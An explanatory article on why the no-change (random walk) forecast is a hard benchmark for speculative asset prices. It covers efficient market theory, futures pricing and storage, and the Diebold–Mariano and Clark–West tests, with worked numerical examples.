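# The random walk as a benchmark for forecasting speculative asset prices

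## The random walk, the efficient market and the no-change forecast

In finance, a random walk is a model of a price in which each change is independent of all earlier changes, as if decided by a coin toss. If a price behaves this way, its past changes don't help predict the next one, and the best forecast of tomorrow's price is today's, unless the price tends to rise or fall on average. Forecasters call this the no-change forecast, or the naïve forecast. It takes no work to make, and for decades it has been the benchmark for models of exchange rates, commodity prices, futures and shares. Few of those models beat it clearly or for long.

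Kaldor (1939), in *Speculation and Economic Stability*, defined speculation as buying goods to resell later, or selling them to buy back later, because of an expected change in price rather than a gain from using them, processing them or moving them to another market. A miller who buys wheat to grind it is therefore not speculating, unlike a trader who buys it because it looks cheap. Keynes (1936), in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, reserved the word "speculation" for "forecasting the psychology of the market" and used "enterprise" for forecasting what an asset will yield over its whole life. On either definition, the price of a speculative asset depends on what buyers expect it to fetch later.

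### Random walks, martingales and futures

Write P(t) for the price on day t. A random walk follows the rule

P(t+1) = P(t) + d + e(t+1),

where e is a shock that averages zero and comes fresh each day from the same distribution, and d is the drift, the average change per day. With no drift, the forecast for every future day is P(t), today's price. With drift, the forecast for h days ahead is P(t) + h × d. Share prices have tended to drift upward, partly because investors demand a risk premium, an expected return that pays them for bearing risk. Researchers usually apply the rule to the logarithm of the price, so that the steps are roughly percentages and do not grow merely because the price has grown.

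Real prices break this rule in at least one obvious way. The Chicago economist Eugene Fama noted in *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970) that large daily changes in share prices tend to follow other large changes, although the direction looks random. In a strict random walk, the size of recent moves would not help predict the size of the next. A looser model, the martingale, allows this pattern because it requires only that a price's expected future value, given present information, equal its present value. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) gives a simple example in which tomorrow's return equals a volatility that traders already know multiplied by a surprise that averages zero. Traders can then estimate the size of tomorrow's move but cannot predict its direction.

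The no-change forecast needs only the looser martingale model to minimize expected squared error. For any forecast, the expected squared error is the variance of the future price plus the square of the gap between the forecast and the expected price. The forecast doesn't affect the variance, so the error is smallest when the forecast equals the expected price, which for a martingale is today's price at every horizon. Andreoletti (2026), in *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series*, derives this result for whole forecast paths, where the best path is a flat line. Forecasters often use "random walk" to mean only this flat line.

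Many speculative assets have more than one price at a time. The spot price is the price for delivery now, and a futures price is agreed now for delivery on a set later date. Suppose that in March wheat costs $200 a tonne on the spot market and $206 for delivery in September. A contract's maturity is the time left until it expires, so the September contract has a maturity of six months in March and three months in June. A forecast's horizon is the time between the day it is made and the day it is for. Someone who takes the $206 as a forecast of September's spot price is using a horizon equal to the contract's maturity. Someone who forecasts in March what the September contract itself will cost a week later has a horizon of one week, although the contract's maturity is six months.

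At expiry, the futures price must equal the spot price. Delcey (2019) explains in *Samuelson vs Fama on the Efficient Market Hypothesis* that any difference would let traders profit by dealing in both markets at once. Before expiry, this arbitrage does not force the futures price to equal the expected spot price, and a risk premium can make them differ.

### From Bachelier to Fama

Jules Regnault applied probability to speculation in 1863, but the first systematic mathematical treatment was Louis Bachelier's thesis on trading in French government bonds, which he defended in Paris on 29 March 1900. Bachelier began from the principle that "the expectation of the speculator is zero" and arrived at a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of price changes whose variance grows in proportion to time. *Louis Bachelier on the Centenary of Théorie de la Spéculation* (Courtault, Kabanov and colleagues,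 2000) points out that this principle amounts to assuming a martingale.

Giacomini (2026), in *Louis Bachelier's Théorie de la spéculation*, found from library registers and surviving copies that Bachelier's thesis circulated fairly widely, although it is usually said to have been forgotten for half a century. Cornell had a copy by April 1900, and a science library in London bought one that July. Giacomini notes that this doesn't prove anyone read them, and few economists seem to have been among the early readers. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Efficiently Controversial* (2010), the mathematician Leonard Jimmie Savage came across one of Bachelier's works in a library in the 1950s and sent postcards to friends, including the economist Paul Samuelson, asking whether they had heard of Bachelier.

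By then others had used data to study the question. In *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (1933), Alfred Cowles examined the records of 45 professional agencies that picked shares or predicted the market. Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle* reprints the results. Between 1928 and 1931, the shares chosen by 20 fire insurance companies did 1.20 percent a year worse than shares in general. Twenty-four financial publications did 4 percent a year worse than the average of purely random performances. This comparison with chance was a precursor of the benchmark test.

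Later writers have presented Cowles as a stronger supporter of randomness than he was. Dimand and Veloce point out in *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices* that others cite a 1937 article by Cowles and Jones as evidence that share price changes have no predictable structure, though the article reported the opposite. In 1944 Cowles also accepted that one unnamed forecaster had a record of success too long to attribute to luck.

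The statistician Holbrook Working drew the distinction between price levels and price changes that underlies the rest of the subject. Working (1934), in *A Random-Difference Series for Use in the Analysis of Time Series*, observed that many economic series, especially commodity prices, look like running totals of random numbers. The changes in price are largely random, although the levels are far from random because each is close to the one before. In 1953 the British statistician Maurice Kendall found much the same in weekly figures for nineteen British share indices, New York cotton and Chicago wheat. Kendall wrote that it was "as if once a week the Demon of Chance drew a random number" and added it to the price.

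None of this explained why prices should behave this way, and Kendall expected economists to reject the idea. Economists took more than a decade to supply a theory. In 1965 Fama argued that competition among sophisticated traders would produce a random walk in share prices. The same year, Samuelson's *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* replaced the random walk with the martingale. It showed that if traders set a futures price equal to the spot price they expect at expiry, the futures price has an expected change of zero. Meanwhile, very large price changes had turned out to be much more common than Bachelier's bell curve allows. This did not rule out the martingale, which does not require the distribution to have a particular shape.

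Fama's 1970 survey gave the theory its standard form. A market is efficient, in Fama's definition, if its prices always "fully reflect" available information, so that nobody can use that information to earn returns beyond the payment for risk. Competing traders will already have acted on it. The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that real markets are like this, and it comes in three strengths, depending on what "available" covers:

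- In the weak form, prices reflect everything in the record of past prices.
- In the semi-strong form, they also reflect other public information, such as earnings announcements and stock splits.
- In the strong form, they reflect even information that only some investors hold, such as the managers of a fund.

A model that forecasts a price from its own history tests the weak form, and one that adds interest rates or published inventories tests the semi-strong form. In 1970, Fama judged that there was no important evidence against either of these forms and only a little against the strong form. He called market efficiency an "extreme null hypothesis" and did not expect it to be literally true.

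### How forecasters keep score

The usual measure of accuracy is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared forecast error, which is in the same units as the price. Dividing a model's RMSE by that of the no-change forecast gives the relative RMSE, which is below 1 when the model is more accurate.

In an invented example, an asset's prices over a five-day week are 100, 102, 101, 104 and 103. The no-change forecast for each day is the previous day's price. A rival forecaster, who believes the price is rising, decides before the week begins to always add 1 to the last price.

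| Day | Price | No-change forecast | Error | Rival's forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 100 | | | | |
| Tuesday | 102 | 100 | 2 | 101 | 1 |
| Wednesday | 101 | 102 | −1 | 103 | −2 |
| Thursday | 104 | 101 | 3 | 102 | 2 |
| Friday | 103 | 104 | −1 | 105 | −2 |

The no-change forecast's squared errors are 4, 1, 9 and 1, which average 3.75, so its RMSE is the square root of 3.75, or 1.94. The rival's squared errors are 1, 4, 4 and 4, which average 3.25, for an RMSE of 1.80. The relative RMSE is 1.80 / 1.94, or 0.93, so the rival's typical error was 7 percent smaller.

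Some researchers instead report the ratio of the mean squared errors, which here is 3.25 / 3.75, or 0.87. Others report the out-of-sample R², which is one minus that ratio, or 0.13. It measures the share of the benchmark's squared error that the model removes. All three numbers describe the same week, and a reader who confuses them could think the model was twice as good as it was.

The win is also weak evidence of skill. Had Friday's price been 102 instead of 103, both forecasts would have had a mean squared error of 4.5 and the ratio would have been 1. Distinguishing skill from luck takes a significance test and many more than four forecasts.

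The example does get the order of events right, because the rival fixed the rule before seeing the prices. That makes it an out-of-sample test, one on data that played no part in building or estimating the model. Without that separation, a flexible enough model can fit any past, even a series of coin tosses. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes the common procedure. The forecaster estimates the model on data up to some date, forecasts from there, then moves the date forward and repeats, so that every forecast uses only what was known at the time.

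Relative RMSEs in this field tend to be very close to 1, and Fama's survey suggests why. In daily data on thirty large American shares from about 1957 to 1962, the correlation between one day's price change and the next averaged 0.026. Fama calculated that even a correlation of 0.06 would explain only 0.36 percent of the variation in the next day's change. A forecaster who used that correlation perfectly would have a relative RMSE of about 0.998.

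### Why errors grow with the horizon

If a price follows a driftless random walk, its value in four days is today's price plus four daily shocks. The shocks are independent and have equal variance, so the variance of their sum is four times that of one shock. The typical error of the no-change forecast is the square root of this variance, so it is only twice as large as at one day, because some of the shocks cancel. In general, a no-change forecast with an RMSE of s at one day has an RMSE of s × √h at h days. This restates Bachelier's 1900 result in terms of forecast errors.

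Under the square-root rule, a price that typically moves by $2 in a day will typically be $4 away after four days, $10 after 25 and $20 after 100. Suppose a model of this price has an RMSE of $2.10 at one day and $9.50 at 25 days. The no-change forecast has RMSEs of $2 and $10 at those horizons, so the model's relative RMSE is 1.05 at one day and 0.95 at 25 days. The model therefore beats the benchmark only at the longer horizon, although its raw error is larger there. Unlike raw RMSEs, relative RMSEs can be compared across horizons. They do not depend on the square-root rule, which real prices follow only roughly, because the model and the benchmark face the same dates and the same shocks.

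Drift matters more at long horizons because it grows in proportion to time, while the typical cumulative shock grows only with the square root of time. Suppose a share index has daily shocks of 1 percent and a drift of 0.03 percent a day. A forecaster who knew the drift exactly would improve on the no-change forecast by less than 0.05 percent over one day and by about 10 percent over 250 days, roughly a trading year. A model of share prices can therefore beat the no-change forecast at long horizons merely by expecting the market to rise, so a random walk with drift is the fairer benchmark there.

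### Why charts of price levels flatter every model

Articles that propose a forecasting model often include a chart in which the lines for forecast and actual prices nearly overlap. The no-change forecast produces the same picture because, plotted daily, it is the price series shifted one day to the right. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that such charts make forecasts look more accurate than they are because readers notice the small horizontal distance between the lines, while the forecast error is the vertical distance, which can be much larger where the price moves sharply.

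Any sensible model looks accurate when its forecasts are compared with price levels, because each forecast is the last price plus some small adjustment. Suppose a price has a standard deviation of $10 around its average over a year and moves by about $1 a day. The no-change forecast then has an error variance of 1 against a price variance of 100, so it "explains" 99 percent of the variation in the price level. It explains none of the variation in the changes, which are the only part a trader does not already know. A chart of forecast changes against actual changes makes this visible, since the no-change forecasts form a straight line at zero and the forecasts of a model with nothing to add form a shapeless cloud.

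## Why efficient markets make price changes hard to forecast, and which prices this covers

Samuelson's 1965 proof does not establish whether the spot price is predictable, so market efficiency can justify a no-change forecast for futures prices without justifying one for spot prices.

### The argument for futures prices

Take a contract that expires on day T, when its price must equal the spot price S(T). Assume that on every earlier day traders set the futures price F(t) equal to the spot price they expect at expiry, given what they know that day:

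F(t) = E_t[S(T)].

Tomorrow they will do the same with one more day's news, so tomorrow's futures price will be tomorrow's estimate of the same S(T). If traders already knew that the news would, on average, lead them to raise their estimate, they would raise it today. Today's best guess of tomorrow's best guess is therefore today's best guess. Statisticians call this rule the law of iterated expectations, and it gives

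E_t[F(t+1)] = F(t).

The futures price is therefore a martingale, however the spot price behaves.

Suppose a commodity's spot price tends to return to a mean of $50. Each month, its deviation from the mean is 0.9 times the previous month's deviation, plus a new shock that averages zero. If the price is $60 today, the deviation is $10, and traders expect it to be $9 after one month, $8.10 after two and $7.29 after three. The three-month futures price is therefore $57.29. Traders expect the spot price to fall by $2.71, but they can't expect to profit by selling the futures contract, because its price already includes the fall.

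After a month with no shock, the spot price is $59 and the futures price is still $57.29. With a shock of +$2, the spot price is $61 and the futures price, with two months left on the contract, is 50 + 0.81 × 11 = $58.91. With a shock of −$2, the spot price is $57 and the futures price is $55.67. Each shock moves the futures price by $1.62, so if the two are equally likely, the futures price doesn't change on average, while the spot price falls by an average of $1.

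In Robert Merton's *Samuelson Interview* (2018), Samuelson calls this kind of return to a mean "red noise", in contrast to the "white noise" of a random walk's independent changes. In "blue noise", a rise makes a further rise more likely. Samuelson also tells Merton, "I have never believed in the true random walk." A price that followed a true random walk for long enough could end up anywhere, and a pea might sell for as much as a Cadillac. Samuelson thought people in finance still did not understand well how a martingale differs from a true random walk.

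### Two no-change forecasts

A forecaster in this market could predict that the spot price will stay at $60 or that the futures price will stay at $57.29. No model can be expected to beat the no-change forecast for the futures price. But the futures price is a better forecast of the later spot price than $60 is, by an amount that can be calculated from the example.

Let ρ be the share of the deviation that remains after a month, h the horizon in months (here equal to the contract's maturity), and V the long-run variance of the spot price around its mean. The futures price errs only because of shocks that arrive after the forecast date, and its expected squared error is V(1 − ρ^(2h)). The no-change forecast suffers the same shocks and also misses the predictable movement back to the mean. Averaged over many starting dates, that movement adds V(1 − ρ^h)², which brings the total to 2V(1 − ρ^h).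 Dividing one by the other and taking the square root gives

relative RMSE = √[(1 + ρ^h) / 2].

| Horizon | Relative RMSE if 0.9 of the deviation remains each month | If 0.99 remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.975 | 0.997 |
| 3 months | 0.93 | 0.993 |
| 12 months | 0.80 | 0.97 |

When 0.9 of the deviation remains each month, half of it disappears in under seven months, compared with almost six years when 0.99 remains. In the slower market, even traders who know exactly how the price behaves forecast only 3 percent more accurately over a year than someone who assumes no change. A spot price can therefore be predictable in principle but still look very much like a random walk in any ordinary data set.

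These ratios are averages over all starting points. When the spot price is exactly $50, the two forecasts are the same. When it is $60 and the monthly shocks have a standard deviation of $2, the three-month futures price has an RMSE of $3.14, compared with $4.15 for the no-change forecast, a ratio of 0.76. Futures prices should therefore have the largest advantage over the no-change forecast when they are far from the spot price. *Evaluating the Forecasting Performance of Commodity Futures Prices* (Reeve and Vigfusson, 2011) found this pattern overall, though unevenly, in commodity data.

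Even so, an efficient futures price can be a poor forecast. In the faster market, its squared error at three months is only 14 percent lower than the benchmark's. Shocks that nobody could foresee cause the remaining error, so a large forecast error does not by itself show that traders overlooked something. A statistical model that uses the same information cannot be expected to do better. A futures price can also be unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero, and still explain little of what happens. Chinn, LeBlanc and Coibion (2005) found roughly this for crude oil in *The Predictive Content of Energy Futures*.

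### What interest, storage and risk add

The proof relies on the fact that the buyer of a futures contract does not pay the price until delivery, and so does not need the contract to earn interest in the meantime. Someone who owns copper, shares or foreign currency has money invested in them. In an efficient market, the expected return on that money must cover the interest it could have earned elsewhere, and some of that return usually comes from a change in price.

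For commodities, Reeve and Vigfusson derive the link from two trades. Suppose copper costs $100 on the spot market, and a year's interest is 4 percent and a year's storage costs 3 percent. If the one-year futures price were $110, a trader could borrow $100, buy copper, store it and agree now to sell it in a year for $110. The total cost would be $107, leaving a certain profit of $3. Traders would repeat this until the futures price was no more than 7 percent above the spot price.

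Now suppose the futures price is $95. An owner of copper could sell it for $100, earn $4 in interest, save $3 in storage and buy the copper back a year later for $95, which would leave a gain of $12. Many owners nevertheless keep their copper, because having it at hand lets them run a factory without interruption or avoid disappointing customers. Economists call this benefit the convenience yield. If R is interest, C the storage cost and Y the convenience yield, all as shares of the spot price S, the two trades together imply

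F = S × (1 + R + C − Y).

In the $95 case, the convenience yield must be 12 percent.

The convenience yield is high when inventories are low, and the cost of storage rises as space fills up. In late 2008, the usual storage facilities for oil were nearly full, and traders were keeping oil in tankers. In December, oil cost about $40 a barrel on the spot market and more than $55 for delivery twelve months later. The gap was mainly the price of storage, although by the formula it was also a forecast that the price of oil would rise.

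Where storage is cheap and stocks are ample, futures and spot prices stay close together, so the two no-change forecasts are nearly the same. Reeve and Vigfusson compared spot prices with futures prices for delivery roughly a year ahead from 1990 through 2010. For nickel, which cost only about 0.7 percent of its value a year to store, the two prices were within 5 percent of each other 73 percent of the time. The figure was 45 percent for copper, 29 percent for crude oil and 24 percent for natural gas, which requires special equipment or underground caverns to store.

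Storage also limits how predictable a spot price can be. In the mean-reversion example, a price of $40 should rise to $42.71 in three months, a gain of 6.8 percent. If interest and storage cost less than that, traders will buy the commodity now and store it, which raises today's price until the expected gain only covers their costs. Traders can't eliminate an expected fall in the same way, because they can't deliver next season's harvest today. Fresh cut flowers are practically impossible to store, so their spot price can rise or fall predictably.

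Risk also creates a gap between the futures price and the expected spot price. Producers sell futures to insure against falling prices, and users of a commodity buy them to insure against rising ones. In the US data that Reeve and Vigfusson examined, producers and users together were net sellers of almost all the commodities, so speculators had to be net buyers. Speculators want an expected gain in return for the risk, so the futures price should lie slightly below the expected spot price and tend to rise.

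In the mean-reversion example, such a premium might lower the three-month futures price from $57.29 to $57.00. The contract would then be expected to gain half a percent over the quarter, although nobody had overlooked any information. With the same $2 shocks, a forecaster who knew the premium exactly would have an RMSE only 0.4 percent below that of the no-change forecast. Samuelson's paper allowed for this case by replacing the expected gain of zero with a constant average percentage gain. A premium that varies over time would make price changes more predictable, again without any inefficiency.

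Leaving risk premiums aside, efficiency has different implications for different prices:

| Price | Expected change in an efficient market |
|---|---|
| A given futures contract | Zero |
| Spot price of a stored commodity | Interest plus storage cost, minus convenience yield |
| Foreign currency | Home interest rate minus foreign interest rate |
| Share | Interest rate minus dividend yield |

Engel and West (2004), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, note that the classic efficient-market model does not imply a random walk in exchange rates. If interest rates are 3 percentage points higher in the United States than abroad, traders who do not need payment for risk must expect the dollar to fall by 3 percent over the year. Otherwise they would expect to profit by moving their money. But the expected fall is only about 0.75 percent a quarter, and the typical quarterly change between 1974 and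 2001 was over 5 percent for five of the six currencies they studied. If quarterly changes have a standard deviation of 5 percent, knowing the expected fall exactly would reduce a forecaster's RMSE by about 1 percent.

### The joint-hypothesis problem

Suppose wheat futures rise by an average of 4 percent a year. Traders may be setting the price too low, or the 4 percent may be fair compensation for risk. A researcher needs a model of the risk premium to tell which, and an error in that model can look like mispricing. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem, because every test of efficiency also tests an assumption about the returns an efficient market would offer. *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia survey, says a "bad model" problem affects some of the research but finds that the evidence still supports important conclusions.

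In their tests of energy futures, Chinn and colleagues define the efficient markets hypothesis as the combination of risk neutrality (traders require no payment for risk) and rational expectations (traders make no systematic errors given what they know). Rejecting the combined hypothesis would not show which assumption was false. *The "Speculative Efficiency" Hypothesis* uses a separate term for the claim that a forward price, one agreed now for later delivery, is the best unbiased forecast of the spot price. Economists can then reject this claim without also rejecting market efficiency.

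Conversely, a random walk does not prove that a market is efficient. Suppose two currencies are equally safe, but one pays 20 percentage points more interest a year, and the exchange rate between them is a driftless random walk. No model can beat the no-change forecast, yet an investor could borrow in the low-interest currency, lend in the other and expect to earn 20 percent a year. In an efficient market, competing traders would eliminate that opportunity. If someone set a share's price each morning by adding the result of a coin toss to the previous day's price, no one could forecast its changes, but the price would reflect no information about the company.

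### Why prices set by fundamentals can look random

Engel and West gave another reason why prices look like random walks. It applies to currencies and shares themselves, and does not rely on traders removing every predictable change. In a simple version of their model, the price s is a weighted average of a fundamental m, such as one country's money supply relative to another's, and the price that traders expect next period:

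s(t) = (1 − b) × m(t) + b × E_t[s(t+1)].

The weight b is the discount factor. Next period's price depends in the same way on the expected price in the period after it, so today's price is a weighted sum of the present fundamental and all expected future ones. If b is 0.5, the present fundamental gets half the weight. If b is 0.98 and each period is a quarter, it gets 2 percent, and fundamentals at least ten years away get about 45 percent.

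Their theorem, published in 2005, requires that some shocks to fundamentals be permanent or nearly so, and that the discount factor be close to one. The price then behaves almost like a random walk, even if changes in the fundamentals are partly predictable. Because the price depends on a sum of fundamentals that stretches decades ahead, a temporary movement hardly affects it. The price does respond to a permanent movement, which changes almost every term in the sum, but it does so as soon as traders learn of it. The price change next quarter therefore depends mostly on news that has yet to arrive.

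Suppose half of this quarter's growth in the fundamental carries over into the next quarter, where a new shock e joins it. Writing Δ for a change from one quarter to the next, the model's solution is

Δs(t) = [0.5(1 − b) / (1 − 0.5b)] × Δm(t−1) + [1 / (1 − 0.5b)] × e(t).

Only the part that depends on last quarter's growth, Δm(t−1), is predictable. As b approaches one, the coefficient on Δm(t−1) shrinks towards zero, while the coefficient on the shock approaches 2. The table gives the relative RMSE of a forecaster who knows this equation exactly. It also gives about how many quarters of data a researcher would need to detect the correlation between successive price changes. The first two sample sizes are Engel and West's, and the third follows from the same method.

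| Discount factor | Coefficient on last quarter's growth | Relative RMSE | Quarters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.998 | 1,600 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.9999 | 40,000 |

Engel and West had at most 110 quarters of data. They put the quarterly discount factor at 0.97 to 0.98, based on published estimates of how strongly the demand for money responds to interest rates. With a discount factor that high and a sample of that size, a researcher could have the right model and still have no realistic chance of showing that it beats the random walk.

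The result also holds in Rudiger Dornbusch's 1976 "overshooting" model, which is famous for its predictable exchange rates. In that model, a currency falls too far after an increase in the money supply and then gradually recovers. Engel, Mark and West (2008), in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*, calculated that with a discount factor of about 0.91 and prices that close 25 percent of the gap each quarter, a forecaster could use this recovery to predict only 1.2 percent of the variance in the exchange rate's movement over one quarter. The predictable share peaked at 2.7 percent over six quarters, equivalent to a relative RMSE of 0.986. They concluded that beating a random walk is not a reliable test of an exchange-rate model, but added that failing to beat it doesn't support a model either, since any model can fail.

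If the theorem explains why forecasts fail, the models have to be tested another way. Engel and West tested whether exchange rates help predict fundamentals, rather than the reverse, as they should if exchange rates reflect traders' expectations. They found such a link in 12 of 36 tests at the 10 percent significance level, where chance alone would produce about four. They called this evidence modest, and acknowledged that exchange rates might instead nearly follow a random walk because unobserved shocks that follow random walks dominate them.

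The discount factor is also open to dispute. *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals: A General Equilibrium Exploration* (2021) embeds the argument in a model of two whole economies. In that model, a discount factor of one produces a near-random walk, but it also implies, contrary to the facts, that the two countries share all the risks to their consumption and that their demand curves for money are flat.

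### Why some predictability should remain

Markets cannot be perfectly efficient if information is costly. If prices already reflected all information, nobody could profit from buying more. People would then stop buying information, and prices would no longer reflect it. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) model this paradox in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*.

In the model, any trader can pay a cost c to observe part of an asset's return, but nobody can observe the rest. Informed traders bid the price up when they see that the return will be high. The other traders try to infer that information from the price, but they can do so only imperfectly because random changes in the asset's supply also move the price. As more traders pay, the price becomes more informative and the advantage of paying shrinks. The market settles when both groups are equally well off after the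 cost, a state that Grossman and Stiglitz call an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". Without the random supply, uninformed traders could infer everything the informed traders know from the price, and no equilibrium would exist.

Their equations also give the size of the informed traders' advantage. If a measures traders' aversion to risk, and some traders pay for information while others do not, the RMSE of an informed forecast of the return, divided by that of the best forecast from the price alone, is e^(−ac), where e is about 2.718. If a × c is 0.01, the ratio is 0.99. More randomness in supply does not change the ratio, because more traders then pay for information until the price is as informative as before. A ratio slightly below 1 is therefore normal for people who pay for research, and it leaves them no better off than those who don't.

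Timmermann and Granger (2002) applied related reasoning to forecasting models in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*. Forecasters constantly look for patterns, and trading on those patterns moves prices. Suppose a share tends to rise by 1 percent on Fridays. Traders who notice will buy it on Thursdays, which raises Thursday's price and reduces Friday's gain. Once many investors know of a stable pattern, their trading is likely to eliminate it.

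This complicates tests against the no-change forecast, because the relation may change partway through the test period. A model can beat the benchmark for several years through real skill and then fail, and a test that averages the two periods may find no advantage. Tests on old data can also make modern methods look more profitable than they could have been. A neural network might find a pattern in prices from 1975 that no trader had the means to find at the time. Timmermann and Granger therefore emphasize that a test of efficiency must look for trading opportunities that were profitable in real time.

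Competition removes only the patterns worth trading on. If a pattern earns 0.05 percent per trade and trading costs 0.1 percent, traders have no reason to act on it, and it can last indefinitely. Competition also leaves in place a rise in futures prices that merely compensates speculators for risk, and the fall in a crop's spot price that everyone expects at harvest.

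## How to tell an accuracy gap from chance

If competition leaves a pattern in prices, a forecaster still has to estimate its size from past data. The error in that estimate can reduce accuracy by more than the pattern improves it, so even a true model can be less accurate than the no-change forecast.

### The cost of estimating a model

Suppose an interest rate known today helps predict next month's price change. Let σ² be the variance of the unpredictable part of the change, and R² the share of the change's total variance that the interest rate explains. A forecaster who knew the true relation would have an expected squared error of σ². The no-change forecast also misses the predictable part, so its expected squared error is σ² / (1 − R²).

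A real forecaster has to estimate the relation. Each coefficient fits some of the noise in the past data and carries it into the forecasts, where it only adds error. With k coefficients and T past observations, the expected squared error is roughly σ² × (1 + k/T). The model therefore beats the no-change forecast only if

k / T < R² / (1 − R²).

If R² is 1 percent, the right-hand side is about 0.01. A model with one coefficient then needs about 100 observations, and a model with five needs about 500. The table gives the expected relative RMSE of a true model with this R².

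| Past observations | One coefficient | Five coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.003 | 1.036 |
| 120 | 0.999 | 1.016 |
| 500 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 2,000 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

Estimating drift, like estimating any other coefficient, adds error to a forecast. Clark and West (2004), in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis*, calculated the effect for a price that has no drift. If a forecaster adds the average past change to the current price, the mean squared error is about 10 percent higher than that of the no-change forecast with ten past observations, and about 1 percent higher with 100. They also simulated 10,000 random walks and forecast each with a two-coefficient model estimated from the latest 120 months of data. Over 144 forecasts, the no-change forecast had the lower mean squared error in 90 percent of the simulations, although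 the two would have tied if the model had used the true coefficients, which are zero.

A poor forecasting record can come from a false model or from a true one estimated with too little data. *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability* (Clark and McCracken, 2009) develops tests that account for this estimation error as well as for whether a variable has any predictive content.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

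Hewamalage and colleagues point out that if a price follows a true random walk, a model can beat the no-change forecast only by chance, and a large enough data set should reveal this. The usual test comes from *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (Diebold and Mariano, 1995). For each date, the researcher subtracts the model's squared error from the benchmark's. This loss differential is positive when the model was closer. The test statistic is the average loss differential divided by its standard error, and a value above 1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level in a two-sided test.

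In the invented week of prices used earlier to explain the RMSE, the rival forecaster's loss differentials are 3, −3, 5 and −3. Their mean is 0.5 with a standard error of about 2.1, so the statistic is only 0.24, even though the rival's RMSE was 7 percent lower.

A researcher can run the test on squared errors, absolute errors, or a measure that penalizes forecasts that are too high more than those that are too low. The errors don't have to be normally distributed, and the two forecasts' errors don't have to be independent of each other. The test gets most of its precision because both forecasts face the same shocks, which largely cancel in the loss differential.

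Detecting a small accuracy gap takes a lot of data. Suppose that price changes are Gaussian, that the forecasts are independent of each other, and that the forecaster knows the true relation, so there is no estimation error. If price changes have a variance of 1, the loss differential has a mean of R² and a variance of 4R²(1 − R²) + 2R⁴. With an R² of 1 percent, the mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.2, about twenty times as large. The researcher then needs about 1,530 forecasts for the expected test statistic to reach 1.96. If the random walk and the competing forecast were tested on separate sets of shocks, the researcher would need about 150,000.

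| R² | Relative RMSE | Forecasts for an expected statistic of 1.96 | Years of monthly data | Years of daily data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.949 | 146 | 12 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 0.975 | 300 | 25 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 1,530 | 127 | 6 |
| 0.36% | 0.998 | 4,260 | 355 | 17 |

The last row is Fama's example of a weak correlation between successive daily price changes. The major currencies have floated only since the early 1970s, so there are fewer than half the months of data that an R² of 1 percent requires. An expected statistic of 1.96 gives only an even chance of a significant result. An 80 percent chance at an R² of 1 percent requires roughly twice as many forecasts, about 3,100, or 260 years of monthly data.

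### The Clark–West test

Many forecasting models reduce to the random walk when all their coefficients are zero. Statisticians call such models nested, and Clark and West proposed a different statistic for them.

Let f be the price change that the model forecasts and r the actual change. The no-change forecast has a squared error of r² and the model has one of (r − f)², so the loss differential is

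r² − (r − f)² = 2fr − f².

If the price is a random walk, the product of the forecast f and the outcome r averages zero, because the two are unrelated. The loss differential, 2fr − f², should therefore average below zero, since f² is never negative. Clark and West correct for this by adding f² back. They average the remaining 2fr over all dates and divide that average by its standard error. Only a positive value counts against the random walk, so the test is one-sided, and a statistic above 1.645 is significant at the 5 percent level.

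Suppose a model forecasts a rise of 2 percent and the price rises by 0.5 percent. The squared error is 0.25 for the no-change forecast and 2.25 for the model, so the loss differential is −2. The Clark–West term is positive, at +2, because the model predicted the direction correctly.

Regressing actual changes r on forecast changes f, without a constant, shows how the two tests differ. If the slope is b, the average of fr is b times the average of f². The average loss differential is then (2b − 1) times the average of f², and the Clark–West average is 2b times the average of f². The model is more accurate than the no-change forecast only if b is above one half, but the Clark–West average is positive whenever b is above zero. If b is between zero and one half, the random walk is false and the model's forecasts tend to have the right sign, but they are more than twice as large as they should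 be, so the no-change forecast is more accurate.

Clark and West found such a case when they used the difference between Swiss and US interest rates to forecast monthly changes in the Swiss franc against the dollar from 1985 to 2003. The model's mean squared error was 12.33, against 12.27 for the no-change forecast, a relative RMSE of 1.002. The Diebold–Mariano statistic was −0.13, but the Clark–West statistic was 1.88, so they rejected the random walk. Their figures imply a slope of 0.47. Halving every forecast would have reduced the mean squared error to about 12.06 and the relative RMSE to 0.991, but a forecaster would have had to know in advance to do so.

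### What simulations show about the two tests

Researchers judge a test by its size and power. Size is how often the test rejects the null hypothesis, here the random walk, when it is true, and power is how often the test rejects it when it is false. In a test at the 10 percent level, the size should be 10 percent and the power as high as possible.

Clark and West based their 2004 simulations on exchange rates, and the model used 120 months of data for each forecast. In the simulations where the random walk was false, the R² was about 2.5 percent. Both tests used ordinary critical values at the 10 percent level.

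| How often the test rejects the random walk | Clark–West | Diebold–Mariano |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk true, 144 forecasts | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| Random walk false, 144 forecasts | 47.9% | 8.7% |
| Random walk false, 240 forecasts | 60.9% | 8.6% |

In simulations where the rival model was true, the no-change forecast still had the lower mean squared error about 47 percent of the time with 240 forecasts and about 33 percent of the time with 1,200. With 1,200 forecasts, the Clark–West test rejected the random walk in about 98 percent of the simulations.

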